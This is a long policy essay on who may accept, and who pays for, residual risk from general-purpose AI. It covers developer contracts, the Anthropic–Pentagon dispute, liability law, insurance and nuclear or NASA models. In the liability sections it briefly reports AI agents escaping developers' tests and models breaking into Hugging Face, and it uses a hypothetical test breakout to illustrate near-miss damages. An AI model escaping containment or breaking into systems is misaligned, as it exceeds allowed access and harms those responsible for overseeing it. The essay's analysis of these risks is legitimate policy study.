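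These terms have a reasonable defence. A developer that charges $600,000 cannot easily insure every use its customers might think of, and the software firm is better placed to test medical answers. If developers had to cover all such losses, they would probably raise their prices or refuse to sell to hospitals.

A cap on the developer's liability is harder to defend when the flaw is in the original model. Suppose the flaw causes 1,000 customers to lose $5 million each, and each contract caps the developer's liability at the $600,000 the customer has paid. The customers lose $5 billion in total, but the developer owes them at most $600 million under the contracts, or 12 per cent of their losses, even though only it could have fixed the flaw. It might also lose their business, and some statutes forbid companies to exclude certain kinds of liability.

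### People who signed nothing

Generally, a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Anthropic's terms state that they bind "the parties and their respective permitted successors and assigns", and the successors and assigns are those who lawfully take over a party's position. The hospital can agree to bear its own losses when the chatbot fails, but it can't agree on behalf of its patients to bear theirs, or on behalf of another hospital to bear the risk that criminals will use the same model to attack it.

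The hospital could give a patient a real choice about her own risk by explaining the chatbot's error rate and offering a telephone line staffed by nurses. Nobody can practically do the same for everyone whom a biological weapon might endanger. A deployer's signature therefore cannot complete the developer's acceptance of catastrophic risk, however many deployers sign.

In many legal systems, though, a contract can give enforceable rights to people who didn't sign it. Two companies can agree, for example, that anyone injured by their product may claim compensation from either of them. Anthropic's standard terms include no such promise. Including one would make victims more likely to be paid, but it wouldn't mean that they had consented to the risk.

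### What customers don't know and can't negotiate

Even when a customer accepts the risk of only its own losses, it often knows too little about that risk. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their business customers reports from security audits, which can help a hospital judge how well the companies protect its data. But their standard terms don't give customers the full results of misuse tests, or a right to test a new version before it replaces the old one. The hospital may learn a little from public reports on the model, but under the contract it takes responsibility for much more than those reports cover.

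A small customer can rarely change this. Anthropic can amend its terms with 30 days' notice, and a customer that dislikes the amendment can leave. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but Anthropic's terms provide that neither party counts as the drafter. State of AI, citing a March 2025 study by TermScout and Stanford, reports that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their liability, while 33 per cent offered an intellectual property indemnity and 17 per cent promised that the product would match its documentation. These figures are second-hand and more than a year old, but they suggest that a customer would not easily get better terms elsewhere.

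Governments get better terms. Under the terms OpenAI offered US government buyers in 2024, material policy changes would not apply to a customer that hadn't agreed to them. Google's government terms don't require an indemnity from customers that are prohibited from giving one. A large bank can presumably win similar concessions. A small clinic has less chance than a large hospital of getting the developer to answer its questions, though its patients are no less exposed.

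Under open-weight licences, it is the developer who cannot enforce the terms. Meta can end the licence of a company that breaks its use policy and require it to delete Llama. But Meta cannot see what a user runs on a private computer, and somebody planning a crime is unlikely to comply. Some licences don't restrict use at all, such as the MIT licence, a standard software licence under which DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

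### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, a customer with far more power than a hospital, rejected two of Anthropic's restrictions. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic gave it looser rules than commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for instance, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

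The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation under two laws.

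Anthropic based its position on its knowledge of the model, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

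The department argued that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have blocked little that the department wanted to do, and the disagreement was mostly about who had the final say. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department's view, arguing that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

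Anthropic's control was weaker than this suggests. The California court found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" on the department. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down, so the department could have ignored the restrictions and Anthropic might never have known.

On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and it set aside one of the designations. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

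A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says the designation rested on a broader law from 2018 and that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility.

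Judge Henderson dissented. In her view, the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, only one of the two designations remains in effect.

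Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its restrictions. The company kept them and lost the customer, which is how a disagreement over acceptable risk normally ends when each side is free to leave. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If refusing a government's terms is that expensive, few developers will refuse, and use restrictions will no longer leave them much authority. Developers may still be able to negotiate some limits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was adding language to its Pentagon deal to prevent domestic surveillance.

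Anthropic was better placed than the department to judge whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a use can be lawful even if the model is too unreliable for it. Whether surveillance law is strict enough is a political question that an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide, though Anthropic was entitled not to take part in the surveillance. The people whom a mistaken strike might kill, or whom the department might watch, were not parties to the contract.

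### When a customer's acceptance would be informed

A better contract could at least make a customer's acceptance of its own risk meaningful. It would first require disclosure of the residual risks. The developer would give the software firm its test results for the exact version on sale, say what it had not tested, and describe how fine-tuning tends to affect the safeguards. The firm would add the results of its medical tests and pass everything relevant to the hospital. EU law already requires some of this documentation. Details that would help an attacker could go to an independent expert, who would advise customers on the implications.

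The customer would also need notice before the model changes. Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates its terms, but a model can change while the terms stay the same. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract, customers got notice if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made a model more willing to recommend doses might not count as a reduction, so it might not trigger notice.

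Five days is also too short for retesting. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 2,000 answers contain a dangerous error, the hospital would have to check about 6,000 answers and find no such errors. If its staff can check 200 a day, that takes 30 days. The developer would therefore need to keep the old version available for at least a month, unless that version is dangerous.

Audit access would let customers check what the developer has told them. Since a hospital can't realistically inspect a developer's laboratory and a developer can't admit 100,000 customers, customers could share an independent auditor with access to the misuse tests as well as the security controls. The contract could require the developer to tell customers what the auditor found. The auditor should also be able to test fine-tuned versions of the model.

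Finally, the contract would name, for each risk, the person who accepts it and can stop the activity. The hospital's medical director might accept the risk of wrong answers, and an executive at the software firm might accept the risk of defects in its fine-tuning. The contract should name someone at the developer who can withdraw the underlying model, rather than the medical director, to accept the risk that strangers will use it to make a weapon.

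## Who pays if the accepted risk materialises

Liability law determines who pays after someone is harmed, but it does not by itself authorise anyone to create the risk. Insurance does not give a motorist the right to drive into a crowd, and a developer that could afford to compensate everyone its model harmed would still not have their consent. Liability does affect the decision to go ahead, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to invest in safeguards.

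### Negligence, defects and dangerous activities

In a negligence case, the victim has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her harm. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is careless if it didn't take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The formula counts everyone's losses, so the firm that declined a $20 million safeguard worth $50 million a year to society could be negligent, even though the safeguard was worth less to the firm than it cost.

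If a criminal encrypts a hospital's records with software that a model helped to write, the developer will say that the criminal alone is responsible. Courts often accept this argument unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer whose own tests showed that one in two hundred determined attempts at misuse succeeds would find it hard to call it unforeseeable.

Under negligence law, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution is not negligent and owes nothing for the harm that its precautions could not prevent, so the victims bear the residual risk.

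Product liability is about the product's condition. The victim has to show a defect, which for a model will usually be in its design or warnings, since every copy is the same. In many US states the victim must also show that a safer design was feasible, which raises many of the same questions as a dispute about reasonable care.

A company that carries out an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law many judges follow, applies this rule to activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Developers could argue that AI is in common use. Victims could answer that training the most capable models is not, because only a few companies do it, just as few people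 blast rock although many drive on the resulting roads. American courts have not settled the point. If they sided with the victims, developers would have to pay for harm from residual risk as well as harm from carelessness.

### The signed page in court

A signed risk acceptance can help either side in a negligence case. The developer can use it to show that it looked for the danger, tested the safeguards and compared the result with criteria set in advance. The victim can use the same document to show that the developer knew about the danger and had a way to reduce it. In the malware example, the document would record that another three months of work might have halved the success rate.

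In many US states, a company that consciously disregards people's safety may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensating the victim. In the best-known example, Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable and that the repairs were cheap, but they sold the car without them. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was severely burned. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981.

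AI developers have been unusually open about the risks they know of. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A victim's lawyer would quote that warning, along with any test results for the model that caused the harm.

Companies may stop documenting their decisions if executives expect their signatures to appear in court. But a company without records can't show that it took care, and both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require developers to document at least part of their reasoning.

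### Assumption of risk

A defendant can sometimes avoid paying, or pay less, because the victim knowingly and voluntarily took the risk. The standard case is a skydiver who signs a waiver. A patient who knew the hospital chatbot's error rate and chose it over a telephone line staffed by nurses might have assumed some of the risk of a wrong answer. Users' conduct has already become an issue in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company answered that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms.

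This defence does not work against bystanders. Somebody who catches an engineered virus did not choose to encounter the model that helped make it, and probably never heard of it. Executives' public warnings don't change this, because a person can know that AI may be dangerous and still be unable to avoid the danger. In a 1969 case about a defective car, the California Supreme Court went further and held that bystanders deserve more protection from defective products than buyers do, since buyers at least have a chance to inspect the product.

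### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will make product liability law much clearer about AI, but it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

The new directive treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. This includes AI systems and software that customers only reach over the internet. The manufacturer is liable, even without fault, if the product lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Neither its own acceptance criteria nor a long list of warnings is therefore a defence. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.

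However, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A developer might make the same argument about a chatbot that recommends too high a dose of a painkiller. The argument seems weak, because the complaint would be about the system that generates the answers, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new rules.

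A fine-tuner that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it does both of these things:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the level of risk.

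This is a much better test than the computing-power threshold in the Commission's guidelines. The software firm that trained a model on 20,000 clinicians' replies used a tiny fraction of the computing power that would make it a provider under the AI Act, but it could easily have increased the level of risk. It would probably be liable anyway, because it sells the chatbot under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about firms that sell AI agents under their own brand.

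A fine-tuner can escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. This defence works well for someone who rebuilds a car with new brakes and can show that the damage relates to the old steering wheel. It is hard to see how anyone could prove the same for a neural network, because training a model on insecure code changed its answers about money and violence.

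The developer's liability for a modification depends on whether the modification was within its control. The directive counts a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A developer that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers would find it hard to argue that only the customer was responsible for the change. A developer that publishes its weights has a better argument that later changes are outside its control, though a victim could reply that a licence permitting changes is a form of consent. As under the AI Act, a developer may be able to avoid responsibility by giving up control.

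### Several defendants and difficult proof

When a defective component causes harm, the makers of the component and of the finished product are each liable for the whole loss. A patient injured by software built on a flawed model could therefore recover the whole loss from the model's developer. The developer, rather than the patient, would then bear the risk that the software firm couldn't pay its share.

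No contract can limit or exclude what the companies owe the victim, and national law cannot cap it. The caps in developers' standard terms still matter when the companies divide the compensation among themselves. A manufacturer may also agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose component it uses, but that agreement does not affect the victim.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect was likely, or that the defect likely caused the damage. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this help.

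The company still has one defence that matters a great deal for general-purpose models. It owes nothing if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time. Residual risk includes unidentified risk, and this defence can leave victims to bear part of that risk. A developer can't rely on its own staff's failure to look, because the test is what anyone could have known. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product.

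### What the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or for any data used for work. A hospital therefore has no claim if a criminal encrypts its records. A patient whose operation went wrong as a result might have one if she could show that the model was defective.

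The directive also excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, although victims may be able to sue under other laws. If an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, for example, the directive does not cover the loss. Free open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but a criminal who downloads an open-weight model makes no product that anyone could sue over.

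Each member state also has to write the directive into national law, and until it does, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Januschewsky (2026) reported on 4 December in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have covered a wider range of harm and given victims more help with procedure and proof. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Commission announced the likely withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice to 6 October. Parliament's internal market committee had also called the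 proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

The question of who pays came up again after AI agents escaped from developers' tests in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the product directive applies only to products sold, supplied or put into use in the EU. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act relies mainly on fines, which go to public budgets, not to victims.

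### Developers and deployers in American courts

In the most informative American case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, but only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, the underlying language model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so no court decided whether the product was defective or how the two companies should share the loss.

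A vendor can also become liable because its customers delegate a decision to it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the case.

Legislators have pulled in opposite directions:

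- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.
- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against developers. Deployers would answer as developers if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.
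- Senator Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would shield developers from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, on condition that the developers publish certain documentation. The professionals would remain responsible for their own work.
- An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most capable models from liability for mass deaths and similar disasters unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published safety reports.

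The RISE Act makes some sense for the hospital's chatbot, since a doctor who knows a tool's limits can check its answers. The case for the Illinois bill is much weaker, because disclosure doesn't help a stranger avoid a disaster, and the bill would remove the developer's liability for harm that no customer can control.

### Why damages fail for catastrophes

A company cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If a catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm and the developer is worth $50 billion, victims get at most five cents for each dollar they lost. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and strict liability does not solve it.

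Causation may be impossible to prove. Suppose an attacker used one of five equally capable models to design a weapon and destroyed the evidence. Each developer is 20 per cent likely to have supplied the help. Courts usually require a probability above 50 per cent, so each developer would win its case, even though one of them contributed to the harm. In 1980 the California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem by making drug companies pay in proportion to their share of the market for a harmful drug. Many other courts have rejected this approach. It also fits AI less well, because the companies all sold the same drug, while AI models differ in their safeguards. A developer with strong safeguards would object to paying the same as a careless rival with equal sales.

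In the worst cases, such as human extinction or the collapse of a country's government, there may be nobody to bring a claim and no court to hear it, so the threat of damages cannot deter anyone from risking them.

### Charging for near misses

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model caused a modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay punitive damages that reflect the larger risk it took. Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

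Suppose a flaw lets AI agents break out of a test, one such incident does $2 million of damage, and experts estimate that one in every 1,000 such incidents would grow into a catastrophe causing $1 trillion of harm. The developer could pay only $50 billion of that, so no court could collect the other $950 billion. To make the developer bear the whole expected loss, a court would add $950 billion / 1,000 = $950 million to the damages for each incident.

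This would give developers a strong reason to fix small failures, and it would work while the company still has money and the courts are still open. But the amount depends on how many such incidents would become catastrophes, which nobody knows, so a jury would have to choose between the parties' experts. If one incident in 100 would become a catastrophe, the addition should be $9.5 billion, and if one in 10,000 would, it should be $95 million.

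American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them here to about $18 million, or 2 per cent of the calculated amount. In 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. States also generally require malicious or reckless conduct for such damages, while Weil wants them to apply without that requirement. State legislatures could change the requirement, and might avoid the constitutional limits by imposing a fee or a fine instead.

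A potential $950 million bill would also make companies reluctant to report incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but a developer facing such a bill might not have disclosed it. A legislature that adopted the proposal would therefore need to impose strict reporting duties, with penalties for concealment larger than the damages. Some catastrophes may also happen without any near miss, in which case nobody would have paid anything in advance.

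### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to have insurance before releasing powerful models. Victims would be more likely to be compensated. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more, which, unlike a lawsuit, would put pressure on developers before anyone is hurt.

An insurer, however, only has reason to reduce losses up to the policy's limit. Suppose a developer must buy $10 billion of cover and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year. The insurer's expected loss is 1/10,000 × $10 billion = $1 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would save $500,000 a year, so the insurer would not offer a discount close to the safeguard's $20 million cost. Insurance works far better for common harms, such as wrong medical answers, where claims are small enough for insurers to pay and frequent enough to show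 who is careless.

A legal duty to insure would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell the cover. A refusal would not prove that a model was dangerous, because insurers also decline risks when they have no data about them. Some people would nevertheless welcome this effect as a test of whether a model is safe enough.

### What insurers cover now

For most businesses, AI cover is shrinking. Older American liability policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered it by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers and has no connection with the standards body ISO, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each removes:

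| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is the source |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The broad wording excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) says includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code. If the software firm's general liability policy contained the broadest of the three forms, the insurer could refuse to pay for the harm to the patient who took too much painkiller. The firm would then depend on its other policies, such as professional liability cover.

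Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed by April to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have one, so the number of affected policies could be much higher or lower. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), which leaves customers to argue about cover after a loss.

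Lyons explains that insurers fear one error repeated many times. A badly adjusted AI camera on a production line can pass thousands of faulty products before anybody notices, and insurers have little past data for setting a price. A flaw in a model that 100,000 deployers share is a larger version of the same problem. A thousand claims on the same day could bankrupt an insurer, even if its premiums would cover a thousand unrelated accidents spread over a year.

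Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that the exclusions will discourage businesses from using AI, and proposes government measures to build up an insurance market. The exclusions make it more likely that a small deployer will be unable to compensate victims. One benefit may be that customers who can no longer insure against a model's faults start to demand better terms from its developer.

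Developers have insurance, but little relative to the harm they discuss. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though its sources disagreed about the amount. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover that settlement. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) adds that a catastrophic incident may exceed any single insurer's capacity.

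### How nuclear law arranges payment

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers could not price a reactor accident and manufacturers would not build reactors without protection from claims. Governments responded with special liability laws. Under the main international conventions, only the reactor's operator is liable, whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was responsible. The operator must also hold insurance or other financial security. Since 2022, the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, has required states to make operators liable for at least €700 million.

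The United States gets a similar result under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065. Victims can in principle sue suppliers as well, but the operator's cover pays for anyone who is liable. It has two layers. Each large plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operator of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With 95 reactors, the total is

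$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

Liability stops at the cap. Congress has promised to consider compensating victims for damage above it, but they have no guaranteed right to that money. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

The Fukushima accident shows how far required cover can fall short. Japan does not cap an operator's liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of cover per site. By the end of 2023 the government expected compensation to reach ¥9.2 trillion, about 77 times as much. The operator, TEPCO, could not have paid this alone. A fund set up by the state has kept it solvent, so the public still bore part of the risk despite TEPCO's unlimited liability.

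Developers of the most capable models could form a pool like the American one. It would pay victims who can't prove which of five models an attacker used. It would also give every developer a financial reason to object when a rival released a model recklessly. But there are far fewer leading developers than reactors. If six companies had to raise the same $16.3 billion with the same first layer, each would have to promise about $2.6 billion. The whole fund would still cover less than 2 per cent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

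The operator of a general-purpose model would also be harder to identify. A reactor has one operator, who controls it and cannot send out copies. A developer that runs its own model is in a fairly similar position, and making that developer solely liable to victims would be workable. For an open-weight model, the law would have to choose between the developer, which no longer controls the copies, and thousands of users, most of whom could not afford the insurance.

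Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure against harm above it. A cap for AI developers would face the same objection and need a stronger justification, since companies are already building these models without a cap. A nuclear operator must also persuade a regulator that its reactor is safe before starting it, and buying the insurance does not get the operator a licence.

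## How other hazardous fields assign the authority

Like nuclear operators, the US military, NASA and federal IT departments need somebody's agreement before they start. Their written rules specify who accepts the remaining risk of a new system, who else has to agree, and what happens if they refuse. Governments also limit the danger that private companies may pose to the public when they launch rockets, build airliners or run reactors. Nobody wrote these rules for general-purpose models, but they draw on decades of decisions, some of them bad, about when a risk was low enough.

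### A battery fire in the US military

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the military's method. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023. For each hazard, engineers rate the severity and likelihood of a possible accident, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

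Suppose the Army is buying 2,000 vehicles, and engineers find that the battery can overheat and kill the crew. The hazard is catastrophic, a category that includes any accident causing at least one death or at least $10 million in losses. The risk level then depends on how likely the accident is, and the standard's appendix gives an example scale for rating that probability.

| Design | Chance of a fatal fire over one vehicle's life | Rating | Who accepts the risk | Must the users agree? |
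|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original battery | 1 in 200 | Catastrophic and occasional: high | The Army's top acquisition official | Yes |
| Battery with a temperature cut-off | 1 in 5,000 | Catastrophic and remote: serious | The executive over a group of programmes | Yes |
| New, less flammable battery | 1 in 2 million | Catastrophic and improbable: medium | The manager of this programme | No |

The Army should expect ten fatal fires (2,000 × 1/200) over the vehicles' lives with the original battery, 0.4 with the cut-off, and 0.001 with the new battery.

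The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies which official must accept each level of risk. The official must do so before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, including in a field test. If later accidents show that a hazard such as fire is more likely than the engineers thought, an official must accept the revised risk, and it may have to be someone more senior.

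For high and serious risks, a "user representative" must also formally agree. This is normally the command that will operate the vehicle or, during tests, the command responsible for the people exposed. The representative's rank must match that of the person accepting the risk. A presentation published by NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, gives the example of a general dealing with another general. Matching ranks is sensible because a captain would find it hard to refuse a general. But the representative is not a member of the crew, and a commander who badly needs new vehicles may be more willing to accept a fire risk than the soldiers inside them.

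The standard specifies who may accept risk but sets no upper limit on how much they may accept. It defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The analysis must consider hazards to the public, but the public has no representative of its own.

The scheme also depends heavily on the probability estimate. The engineer who assesses the hazard works for the programme manager, and a rating of "improbable" lets the manager accept the risk without asking a superior or the users. The top severity category starts at one death, so the scale does not distinguish a single death from a very large accident. On the standard matrix, a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a million people would be a medium risk, which a programme manager could accept alone. The department allows programmes to use a modified matrix with formal approval,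 and this case would certainly need one.

For software, whose failures are hard to predict from past records, the standard relies less on probability. It combines the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has, including whether it acts autonomously. This determines how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the software. If the programme skips this work for the most critical functions, the risk counts as high and the most senior official must sign for it.

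### Who has to agree at NASA

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) assigns each decision to accept a risk to "a single responsible, authoritative individual" and does not allow a committee to make it. This individual is usually the project manager, who signs a form that records the technical case, the assumptions, the total risk and the reasons for accepting it. Before accepting a safety risk, the manager must also find that everything practical has been done to reduce it.

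A technical authority, a specialist in safety, engineering or health who does not report to the project manager, then has to judge whether the technical case is sound, whether this manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. If the specialist says no on any of these points, the decision moves up a level. A more senior manager can still go ahead, so this is weaker than a veto, but the project manager can't ignore the objection. Even when the specialist agrees, the project manager must report the acceptance one level up so that somebody can track the total accepted risk.

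NASA learned the value of this independence from accidents. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigators recommended making an independent technical authority responsible for safety requirements and any waivers of them. The shuttle programme had been deciding when to waive its own requirements while under pressure to stay on schedule.

At NASA, the people exposed to a risk must also consent to it through representatives. Astronauts' official spokesperson and their chain of supervisors have to agree on their behalf. The NASA Administrator consents on behalf of the public to "any exposure to human safety or property risk". ISO's guidelines have no equivalent role. The President nominates the Administrator and the Senate confirms the choice, so the public has a distant say in who accepts risks for it. But the Administrator also runs the agency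 that wants to launch, and so is not a neutral judge.

NASA also treats some decisions as risk acceptances even if nobody calls them that. These include proceeding past a major milestone, relaxing a safety requirement and cancelling a promised test. Before loosening a threshold in its safety framework, an AI developer under this rule would have to make a written case for the extra risk and have an independent specialist assess it.

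When one part of NASA takes delivery of a system from another organisation, it takes over the outstanding risks, including those the supplier had already accepted. It must base its decision on the findings of the supplier's technical authority and on an independent evaluation by its own technical authority. Refusing responsibility for the risks in effect means refusing delivery. The software firm and the hospital in the chatbot example also take on risks from a supplier, but they get no such evaluation under the developer's standard terms.

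### Accepting risk to the nation

Federal agencies follow the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2018. According to NIST's FAQ, an agency must have a valid authorisation before it puts a system into operation. The authorising official grants this authorisation.

That official accepts risk to others as well as to the agency. Under the control that requires authorisation, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, senior officials "explicitly accept the risk" to individuals, other organisations and the nation. If a federal agency shared tax records with fifty states through one system, for example, its official would also accept the risk that thieves could use the system to reach the states' own computers. ISO/IEC 27001 gives its risk owner no such mandate to accept risk to outsiders.

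The authority to accept a federal system's risk comes from public office. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CA-6 Security Authorization* contains an older version of the security control, which calls authorisation "an inherently federal responsibility" and so requires authorising officials to be federal employees. Under that rule, a contractor could build and run a system but could not accept its risk for the government.

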